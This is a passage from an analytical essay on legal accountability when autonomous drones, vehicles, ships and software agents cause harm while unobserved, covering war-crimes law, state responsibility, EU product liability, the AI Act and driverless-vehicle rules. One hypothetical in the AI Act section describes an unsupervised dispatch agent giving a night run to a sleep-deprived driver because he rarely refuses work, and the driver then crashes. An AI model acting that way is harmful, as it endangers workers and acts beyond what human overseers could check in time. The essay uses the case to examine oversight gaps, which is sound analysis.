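Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia selected a category of target, not a victim. He thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while unobserved is unlikely to face prosecution. That is a fair prediction, but choosing only a category is a poor defence. A gunner who shells a crowded market in order to hit civilians is guilty even if he does not pick out a particular victim.

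Losing contact does not change the legal standard, but it makes it harder to prove what the lieutenant knew. If the lieutenant had seen the queue over a video link and done nothing, prosecutors could ask why. When there is no link, they need evidence from before the launch, such as a reconnaissance photograph of people holding oil cans.

Such cases are hard to prove even when commanders can see something. In September 2009 Georg Klein, a German colonel, called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz in Afghanistan. It killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. Klein had infrared video from aircraft overhead, and an informant had said that everyone there was an insurgent. German prosecutors dropped the case in 2010 because they accepted that he had believed this. The lieutenant, who had no video, could make the same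 defence more easily. An army can still discipline an officer for skipping a required check, which is much easier to prove.

### The colonel who heard nothing

The colonel ordered the launch and could be guilty of ordering a crime. Command responsibility is a separate basis for liability. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish those crimes.

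The Yugoslav tribunal used a narrower phrase, "had reason to know". In 2004, its appeals judges interpreted that phrase in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general in Bosnia, and rejected negligence as a basis for guilt. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that they required that information actually available to the commander should have put him on notice of crimes. The paper also quotes their remark that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The judges made that remark when discussing the ordering of crimes, for which they required awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. It therefore helps the colonel as the person who ordered the launch, before the question of his failure to supervise arises.

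Under Blaškić, reading in a manual that the drone sometimes hits the wrong target would not be enough to put a colonel on notice. If the drone sends nothing back, the colonel learns nothing more from it, and could order such flights for a year without ever being on notice unless somebody else reported the results.

The Rome Statute protects the colonel less. Judges at the International Criminal Court said in 2009 that the statute's phrase "should have known" obliges commanders to take active steps to find out what their forces are doing. They were considering the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. A colonel who never sent a reconnaissance flight after a strike or looked at the local news might fail that test. Yet Bemba won his appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered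 the difficulties of a commander far from his troops. So distance may still excuse a commander who knows something is wrong and does little about it.

The colonel's actions after 19:00 are judged differently because the colonel now has the information in the news report. Another launch at the same yard at the same hour would be hard to defend under any standard.

Command responsibility also requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, and a drone cannot form an intention. If the lieutenant honestly expected an empty yard, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish, and even a perfect video of the strike would not change that. Treating the drone as a subordinate whose acts count as crimes, without a guilty mind somewhere, would punish commanders for accidents, and a court could hardly do it without a change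 to the treaty.

The people who built the risk into the drone may be better candidates for criminal liability. Before the colonel received it, someone had set the confidence level its software must reach before it dives. In his Lieber Institute article, Jenks takes up an idea that Geoff Corn, another law professor, calls procurement or acquisition accountability. Testers would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might misidentify its targets, and failed to limit the danger when they could have. This would cover decisions that people made with the evidence available to them. However, existing war-crimes law does not clearly provide for such liability, and a tester who signed a report years before an attack is very unlikely to have intended anyone's death.

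### The state answers for what its army launches

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 4 of the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. The attack on the depot was therefore the state's act, whoever launched the drone and whatever software chose the tank. In 2022 the UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons likewise accepted that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving such weapons.

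*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that commentators often cite Article 8 instead, which concerns private groups. The International Court of Justice has interpreted that article as requiring the state to have effective control of the operation. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the court held that even financing and equipping the rebels and selecting their targets was not enough. If this test applied to an army's own drone, the state could avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody controls a drone that nobody can contact. Article 4 rules out that argument because it makes the state responsible for the conduct of its own army. But if a volunteer militia launched the drone, the state could again argue that it lacked effective control.

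An attack is therefore still attributable to the state even if nobody could watch it, but claimants must also show that the state broke a rule. They need not prove what the lieutenant or the colonel was thinking. It could be enough that the army had no procedure for finding out when civilians used the yard. If the army took every feasible precaution and the expected harm was not excessive, the attack was lawful. Jenks stresses that the law of war gives victims of lawful collateral damage no remedy.

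The army itself holds the evidence about the precautions it took, but international judges can partly make up for that by drawing inferences. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody had seen who laid the mines. Because Albania alone controlled the area, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference. In 1949 it held Albania responsible, reasoning that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had failed to warn the ships. A court could take a similar approach to an army that alone holds the records of its drone.

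Most international courts can hear a case against a state only if it consents. States that pay compensation often do so without admitting fault. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, but it did not accept legal liability.

### Should states pay without proof of guilt?

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, would make such payments a duty. In 2016 she proposed "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. She compared autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which caused so many accidental injuries that accident law had to develop. Her proposal first covered serious violations of the law of war, and in 2022 she extended it to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

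Under the broader version, the families of the people in the queue would have to show that the army's drone had killed their relatives, but not what the lieutenant expected to find in the yard. That suits unwatched weapons, because wreckage can often identify a drone's owner but rarely shows what anyone was thinking. The army would also have a financial reason to attack at night or buy better software.

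The states that fight most would pay most, so they are the least likely to agree. The amount would also be hard to set, because a rich army might treat a small payment as an operating cost, while a large one would increase opposition. Some critics would worry that defenders would have an incentive to store fuel beside houses, since the attacker would have to pay for the harm. A tribunal could reduce the award in such cases, but it would then need to investigate the defender's conduct during the war.

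There is also a moral objection that soldiers may stop caring about the difference between a lawful attack and a reckless one if both lead to the same compensation. This objection is much stronger against replacing prosecutions with compensation than against having both. It would still be hard to prove which army the drone belonged to where both sides use the same commercial parts.

Victims who sue today face older barriers, including state immunity. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for its army's crimes in the Second World War, because one state is generally immune from the courts of another. Ukraine's Supreme Court refused Russia that immunity in April 2022, so families in Zaporizhzhia can sue at home, but collecting damages abroad is much harder. They can also file with the Register of Damage that the Council of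 Europe set up in 2023, which records claims against Russia but does not pay them.

Suing the attacking state in its own courts may fail as well. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court ruled against relatives of people killed at Kunduz, holding that the country's law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad. Germany had already made a humanitarian payment of $5,000 to each affected family.

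Weapons makers share some of the state's protection from lawsuits. After the Vincennes shooting, relatives sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because the law bars suits over combat in wartime. A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives contractors another defence. They are not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. That defence may fit learned software less well, because a government can approve an accuracy figure but nobody specifies every object the software will classify as a tank.

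### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC thinks existing law rules out many autonomous weapons, but wants a treaty because states disagree about which ones. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. They could operate only where there are no civilians, with limits on time, area and the number of strikes.

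The ICRC's position on supervision is more flexible than Devitt's account suggests. Its position paper calls for people to be able to supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. An army facing heavy jamming could meet this condition with a timer.

The limits on targets and places would therefore do more to restrain an unwatched weapon. The depot drone would break both. A civilian fuel yard becomes a military objective only through an army's use of it, and that use can stop while the drone is in the air. The drone would also break the limit on places because civilians were nearby.

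However, the ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select their own targets. The army could enter the coordinates of one tank, send an ordinary long-range drone and kill the same eight people after the same 40 minutes without contact. Only the existing rules on precautions would then protect the people in the queue, which is a good reason to enforce those rules whatever happens to the treaty.

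### The decision in Geneva

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, governments first agreed in 2013 to hold expert talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a list of elements for a future instrument. In another UN transcript, the group's chair explained that the group had understood its definition to cover any weapon that can itself choose which objects to attack within a category that people have set. The depot drone would count, because it chose which tank to attack within the category "storage tanks" that people had set.

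The ICRC had urged governments to keep the July draft intact and strengthen it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft's detailed measures on human judgement and control, but regretted that it did not ban weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The final text was weaker than the July draft. Austria complained in the September UN transcript that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human control. France said the experts still had to settle how accountability would work in practice.

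Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the text covers human control before and during deployment, but only what people did before launch can matter once a drone has lost contact. He also criticizes it for giving no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

Governments came to the November review conference with very different aims. The United States set out its position in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) summarises in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. UNN's *US and Russia may block negotiations on restrictions on autonomous weapons* describes the compromise that Britain, Germany and France proposed. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, lists the seven countries that asked for treaty negotiations. The other positions are in the two UN transcripts.

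| Country | What it sought | Its main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument | States can adopt and update such rules faster, and autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians |
| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions | Existing law applies fully, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| Türkiye | A framework that creates no new duties | Control need not mean constant direct control in every phase |
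| India | Ample time for talks and exchanges about national practice | States face different threats, and rules should not stigmatise new technology |
| China | A mandate acceptable to all | Rules should keep developing within the convention |
| Britain, Germany and France | Negotiations that leave the legal force open | Any outcome needs broad support |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a protocol with bans and restrictions | Technology is outpacing diplomacy, and national interpretations may diverge |

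The American case has some merit. A drone that recognises a tank precisely may need a smaller warhead than a missile that might land 50 metres away, and a ban could prohibit that drone. Non-binding guidance could also change as quickly as the software. But a government can ignore guidance without breaking the law, and the disagreements over Article 57 are about what the law already requires. Guidance that doesn't address those disagreements would do little to protect the next queue at a depot.

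Binding rules have wide support. Edwards reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so this support was not enough for it to adopt binding rules.

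Early on 21 November, after five days of talks, the parties agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or "elaborate", according to WFTV. The experts may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The parties will decide on the legal form once the text is complete, according to the Swiss foreign ministry, cited in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

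The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" that leaves a binding treaty possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are accurate, since the United States and Russia have agreed to help write a text they could have blocked, but either can still stop it from becoming law in 2028.

If that happens, supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 when they found its rules on landmines too weak. Such a treaty would bind only the states that join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack.

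## Who is liable when an unwatched commercial system causes harm?

When a delivery drone wrecks a family's greenhouse, the family is in a better legal position than the relatives of the people killed at the fuel depot. The drone's operator is probably a registered company with insurance, and state immunity does not protect it. But the family still has to show why the company should pay, and the company may not know what its drone was doing.

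A lawyer would consider three grounds for liability. Negligence makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes them pay for harm from certain activities, such as flying aircraft, however careful they were. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, usually even if no one proves it was careless.

Suppose the drone's link fails over a German town at 14:05. It is programmed to wait when this happens, so it hovers. At 14:26 it comes down through the greenhouse and does €9,000 of damage while nobody is at home. The operator finds out at 14:40, when a neighbour telephones.

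### A fault that nobody saw

An engineer examines the wreck and thinks there is a 40% chance that a defective battery gauge caused the crash, which would be the manufacturer's fault, a 35% chance that the operator's poor maintenance caused it, and a 25% chance that the drone hit a bird. So one of the two companies was probably at fault. But English and American courts normally require a claimant to show that a particular defendant's fault was more likely than not the cause, and German courts usually require more certainty than that. The chance that either company's fault caused the crash is below 50%, so the family could lose against both.

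The 21 minutes without a link could decide the case, because video of the descent would have shown whether there was a bird. If there was none, the chance that the gauge was the cause rises to 40/75, or 53%, which is just enough to win in England.

Courts were deciding liability for unseen faults long before drones existed. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street, and nobody could say why. The judges held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the flour dealer had to prove otherwise. This reasoning works best when one business controls everything that could have gone wrong. It is harder to apply to a drone, which may have one company's airframe, run another's navigation software and use a third's mobile network, and whose signal someone may have jammed.

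### What the EU's new product rules change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products, including software, that first go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. It makes several parts of the family's claim easier.

The family must still prove that the drone was defective, that the family suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Once the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as photographs of the wreck and a report of calm weather, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to provide it in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of sensor readings. Disclosure must be proportionate,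 and judges can protect trade secrets.

In four situations, the court presumes what the family would otherwise have to prove.

| Situation | What it might look like here | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It refuses to hand over the flight log | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The drone lacks a warning system that the law requires | A defect |
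| There was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use | The drone dives at full speed on a calm day | A defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The log stops at 14:05 and the gauge burned | A defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. If the drone sank slowly because its battery was low, as its manual describes, there was no obvious malfunction, even though the glass broke. The family would then have to argue that people are entitled to expect a delivery drone to check what is underneath before it lands.

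The last row of the table seems written for accidents that nobody saw, but the directive does not define "likely". If a court takes it to mean more than 50%, the engineer's 40% is too low and the rule does not help the family. A lower threshold would mean that manufacturers sometimes pay for accidents caused by birds. National courts will have to decide, and they may well differ.

Evidence about other drones could help the family. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The EU's Court of Justice held that a device from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that that device was faulty. If this model's battery gauges fail ten times as often as those in other models, the family could rely on that without knowing what this gauge showed at 14:26. The family would still have to connect the gauge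 to the crash, though a court presumes that link when the damage is typical of the defect.

The directive also removes some of a manufacturer's usual defences. A manufacturer normally does not have to pay for a defect that arose after the sale, but it does if the defect comes from software under its control or from a missing safety update. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning. The programmer in Matthias's argument could say that the machine had learned a behaviour after delivery, but that would be a weak defence under the directive. If the drone was defective and someone had also jammed it, the manufacturer would still owe the family the full amount.

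### Business losses and bad settings

The directive protects logistics companies less than families, because only natural persons can claim and property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded. If the drone had hit the commercial nursery's greenhouse next door, the directive would not have covered the broken glass. It also does not cover most damage to warehouses, lorries or freight.

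The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. If the drone worked perfectly but its operator should have chosen "return" over "wait", the family needs a different claim against the operator. However, a delivery company that builds drones for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the directive applies to it even if it never sells one.

A drone sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2029. The new presumptions will therefore not apply to many drone accidents for several years.

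Software agents mostly cause financial losses, which the directive covers only if they result from an injury or the kinds of damage it lists. If the warehouse's purchasing agent orders 40 tonnes of the wrong fuel overnight, the company's position depends on its contracts. A Singapore case suggests how a court might treat the order. In April 2017 a fault on a currency exchange run by Quoine led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price, in favour of the trader B2C2. Nobody had approved the individual trades, and Quoine cancelled them the next day. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known and intended.

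Examining the programmer's knowledge works for a program that follows rules somebody wrote. An agent built on a language model may choose a price that no programmer considered, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court should examine. A company that leaves such an agent running overnight should assume that the agent's orders are binding, and should agree with its suppliers on a right to cancel them.

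### The AI Act and the overseer who is asleep

The EU's AI Act is mostly about preventing harm. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including by overriding or stopping them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

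Much of logistics falls outside these rules. The Act leaves drones, road vehicles and marine equipment largely to transport law, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses also omits ordinary purchasing agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. But the list does include software that allocates work based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits, so a haulage company's dispatch agent could be high-risk if it assigns runs according to how each driver has behaved.

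Suppose an unwatched agent assigns runs to sixty drivers overnight. At 01:00 it moves a night run to a driver who has hardly slept, because that driver rarely refuses work, and at 04:00 the driver crashes. The supervisor reads the log at 06:00. The log may be complete, and the supervisor may have full authority to stop the agent, but the supervisor learned of the change too late to use that authority.

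For suppliers, Nannini and colleagues write, the difficulty is that an agent carries out intermediate steps without approval, while Article 14 assumes that people can oversee it effectively. They argue that any technical standard for Article 14 has to address this gap. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, adding a supervisor to such an agent would not make it lawful.

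One remedy they discuss is to limit an agent's privileges with controls outside the language model. At the haulage company, the rota database could reject any run the agent assigned that would leave a driver with less than 11 hours' rest. This would prevent the bad assignment without anyone having to be awake. Such controls cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, but the same is true of a supervisor's checklist.

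The Act's logging duties may eventually help claimants under the product rules. According to the directive's preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging breaks a mandatory safety requirement, so a court could presume it is defective. Deleted logs are a harder problem for claimants. An injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the organisation using the system may delete its logs after six months. Courts can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it still has, so a company that deleted its logs on schedule might avoid the presumption of a defect that applies when a defendant withholds evidence.

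### Driverless lorries in Britain

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. A lorry does not count as travelling autonomously if a remote driver is watching the road, ready to brake.

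When a vehicle qualifies, legal responsibility for its driving can move to a company called the authorised self-driving entity. The UK government's *Written statement to Parliament* explains that the "user-in-charge", a person who must be on board, is not responsible for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is engaged. For journeys without such a person, the Act provides for licensed operators. This suits unwatched lorries because it does not depend on finding a person who could have braked.

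Victims are compensated mainly under a 2018 law, which requires an automated vehicle's insurer to pay if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A van driver hit by a driverless lorry would need to show that the lorry caused the crash, but not what was wrong with its software. Insurers will need the vehicle's data to establish whether a person or the system was driving, which Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls fundamental to investigating liability. The law does not cover goods that the lorry is carrying for payment, so their owner has to rely on the haulage contract.

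Most of this is not yet in effect. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the rules on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but they do not apply to freight.

The government has also consulted on ten draft safety principles. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes them, and the closest to a lost-link rule would require a vehicle to recognise its design limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. For a lorry that depends on remote help, the strategy should cover losing contact. Stopping at the roadside is the obvious choice, but it needs testing too, since Cruise's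 taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over as programmed.

### Delivery drones in the United States

American drone law currently assumes that somebody is watching. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the current rules, Part 107, require a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The proposed Part 108 would set general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, replacing what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions.

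The proposal would also change who is answerable. *Part 108*, a guide from the drone software company AirData, says Part 107 was written for individual pilots and Part 108 for organisations. That makes sense when software flies the route and an employee watches a map of many drones. The proposed limits include a 400-foot ceiling and a requirement to launch from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

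Part of the proposal could shift blame to people outside the drone company. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport. If a drone without a link hit such an aircraft, the drone's operator could argue that the pilot should have kept clear. That duty would be hard to meet for a pilot who may not be able to see a small drone.

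The final Part 108 rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still unpublished days before its legal deadline of 7 December. In July, a Department of Transportation official said the rule would be very close to the public proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026). Until it takes effect, an operator's duties when a link fails depend largely on the conditions of its waiver or exemption. Part 108 will also require records, but it is a safety rule, and state law will still govern most claims for damage.

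### Crewless ships and the master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has kept the oldest answer in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which makes one human master responsible for a ship's safe operation at all times, whatever software is steering. The master may work from a control centre on land if nobody is on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

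Of the three regimes, the code has the most detailed provisions on lost communication. Each ship has an operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which it can operate safely, and one or more fallback states for when it leaves those conditions. Its designers have to define the fallback states in advance, assess their risks and make them testable. If the connection fails or becomes too poor, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary, and its machinery must be able to cope without the link. After a security incident, the ship should stay in the fallback state until secure communication returns.

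But the code also expects the master to have the means to intervene when necessary, which a master without a connection does not have. da Luz (2026), in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap", in which someone has a responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. He wants trials of the code to include poor connections and failed attempts to override the ship, because these reveal more than uneventful voyages do. This seems right. The master's responsibility during a blackout should depend mainly on the fallback state and on whether it was reasonable to sail.

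As da Luz points out, the code does not settle civil or criminal liability. In many countries, a 1910 convention governs collisions between ships. It requires proof of fault and rules out legal presumptions of it. If the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own losses. This is especially harsh on the owner of a fishing boat hit at night by a ship that nobody was watching, who may struggle to prove what happened.

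The owner would need the ship's log. The code requires records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, but they must be kept for only 30 days, and the duty to hand them over is owed to governments and marine investigators. If the collision happened on the third day of a 25-day crossing, the ship would reach port 22 days later, leaving eight days to secure the data.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and excludes warships. In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO expects governments to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would apply from January 2032.

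| | UK Act | US Part 108 | IMO code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is mainly answerable for safety | The authorised company, and a licensed operator if no user-in-charge is aboard | The organisation flying the drone | The master, aboard or ashore |
| What happens when contact fails | A draft principle requires a strategy for reaching design limits | Waiver or exemption conditions apply until the new rule does | The ship enters a predefined fallback state when necessary |
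| Who compensates an outsider | The vehicle's insurer, under the 2018 law | Whoever is liable under state law | Usually the shipowner, if the claimant proves fault |
| Status in early December 2026 | Partly in force | Final rule unpublished | In effect but voluntary |

### The same greenhouse in Germany and Arizona

In Germany, the family may not need the new directive. German aviation law makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, pay for accidental damage from its flight even if nobody was careless. The keeper is normally the company that operates it. The family has to show that the drone broke the greenhouse, which is easy because it is still inside. The commercial nursery next door could use the same law. For damage on the ground, this older rule addresses the problem of unseen faults better than the directive's presumptions do.

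The directive becomes useful if the operator is insolvent, or if the family's home insurer pays for the repair and takes over the claim. The insurer could then sue the manufacturer and ask for the log.

If the greenhouse were in Arizona, where two Amazon drones hit the same crane in 2025, the FAA could penalise an operator that broke the conditions of its waiver, but the penalty would not pay for the glass. The family would sue the operator for negligence, the manufacturer for a defective product, or both. Under American procedure, the family's lawyers would have broad rights to demand documents before trial, so they could probably get the log if it still existed. If the log did not explain the crash, they would ask a jury to infer negligence from the crash itself, as the English judges did with the flour barrel. Breaking a safety rule can also be evidence of negligence, so Part 108 would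 give claimants a common standard.

| What the evidence shows | Germany | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| A defective battery gauge caused the crash | The operator or the manufacturer pays | The manufacturer pays |
| The manufacturer withholds the log | The court presumes a defect | The judge can penalise it, and may let the jury assume the worst |
| The log stops at 14:05 and the cause is unknown | The operator pays | The family wins only if the jury infers negligence or a defect |
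| The greenhouse belongs to a business | The operator pays, but the directive does not help | The business can sue much as the family could |

The result would also vary among U.S. states. New Jersey, for example, makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, although the law long predates delivery drones. In a state that requires such proof, a family with a claim of about $10,000 might have to pay an engineer more than that to explain what happened in those 21 minutes.

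## How should people, organisations and machines share accountability?

The German family whose greenhouse the drone destroyed can collect compensation from the drone's operator without finding out why it crashed. But an army or company that wants to prevent another accident has to work out whose choices led to this one, and each person involved can usually blame somebody else.

Suppose a military convoy of five driverless lorries is carrying food and fuel to a base at night. Jamming cuts contact at 01:00. At 01:40, outside a village, the third lorry hits and kills a man leading a donkey across the road. The convoy drives on, and the army learns of the death when contact returns at 04:00. The lorry's log shows that its software recognised the man from 20 metres away instead of the usual 80. An inquiry finds that the designers had trained the software on very few pictures of people with animals,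 and that the operator had set the lorries to drive at 60 kilometres an hour if they lost contact, although the manual recommended 30. The lorry could have stopped within 20 metres at 30 kilometres an hour and within 80 metres at 60.

### Answering for one's own choices

The most familiar proposal is to hold each person accountable for the choices they controlled. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a paper for the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) apply this to a similar convoy. In their example, a driverless lorry travelling from Kuwait to bases in Iraq hits a young man who steps into the road in a small town. They trace responsibility to the people who plan and run the operation, those who build or check the robot, and those who design the procedures and training. Any of them is accountable if they could have foreseen the danger and had an alternative.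 Nobody is accountable if an unpredictable dust storm blinds the sensors, but the designers are accountable if they failed to tell the commander about the sensors' limits.

For the convoy, a slightly finer division might look like this:

| Role | Choices this person controlled | What an inquiry would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Training pictures; what a lorry does after a collision | Did anyone think about farmers with animals? |
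| Tester | Conditions of the trials; wording of the report | Did the report mention late recognition at night? |
| Buyer | Equipment and contract terms | Why did the army turn down thermal cameras? |
| Commander | Route, hour and whether to go at all | Could the convoy have avoided the village? |
| Operator | Speed and other settings | Why 60 and not 30? |

In St Amant and colleagues' example, the lorry stops and reports the collision at once, and the driver of the lead vehicle goes back to help. Nobody could go back for the man with the donkey, and if the lorry had only injured him, he would have lain by the road for more than two hours before anyone in the army knew. The duty to help therefore falls on whoever decides beforehand what a lorry does after hitting someone. This duty is easy to leave off the list because a driver in an ordinary convoy would stop or call for help.

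Listing more roles does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) defines an army's accountability surface as the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held to account for undue harm. The term is adapted from computer security, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get at it. If an army's accountability surface is small, no one will face consequences for most of the harm. Holland Michel thinks automation tends to shrink it. An error early in the chain can pass through many people who could not have detected it, and the more people there are, the harder it may be to work out who is responsible.

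The convoy shows how that can happen even if everyone is fairly conscientious. The designers may have known about late recognition and thought it acceptable, because a lorry driving at the recommended 30 could still stop. The operator may have thought 60 acceptable, because the lorry normally recognises people from 80 metres. Each relied on an assumption about the other's work, and no one had the job of checking the two assumptions together. The five partial duties therefore leave a gap unless somebody also has a duty to check how they combine.

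Having several checkers can also make each of them less careful. Suppose one person working alone would catch nine dangerous plans in ten. Five such people, all equally careful and independent, would miss only one plan in 100,000. But if each relaxes because four others are also looking, and catches only three in ten, the share of dangerous plans that get past all five is

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

or about one in six, which is worse than one careful person would do.

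Holland Michel advises listing the ways the system and its users could fail, and asking who would be accountable for each failure. For the convoy, the list should include combinations of failures. An army could then name one officer to answer for the combinations, as the IMO code names one master for a ship. That officer would need access to the test reports and the power to stop the convoy. Without both, the officer would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

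The army can also be at fault as an organisation. In the international relations article *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) argues that states and other formal organisations can bear duties of their own because they can deliberate and act as single bodies. On this view, the army may be to blame for having no procedure for getting the test report to the person setting the speed, even if creating one was nobody's job. Erskine does not think this applies to a loose "coalition of the willing", which has no structure for making decisions as a single body. If the convoy belonged to such a coalition, the inquiry would have to look at each member state.

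People accused of wrongdoing often list everyone else who was involved, to make their own part look small. Erskine argues that responsibility need not shrink when people share it. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, warns against the opposite habit of blaming only the last person in the chain. He compares it to blaming a nurse for a medication error that clearly came from the way the hospital organised its work. The operator who typed "60" is in much the same position if the commander insisted that the convoy arrive before dawn.

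### Counting what would have had to change

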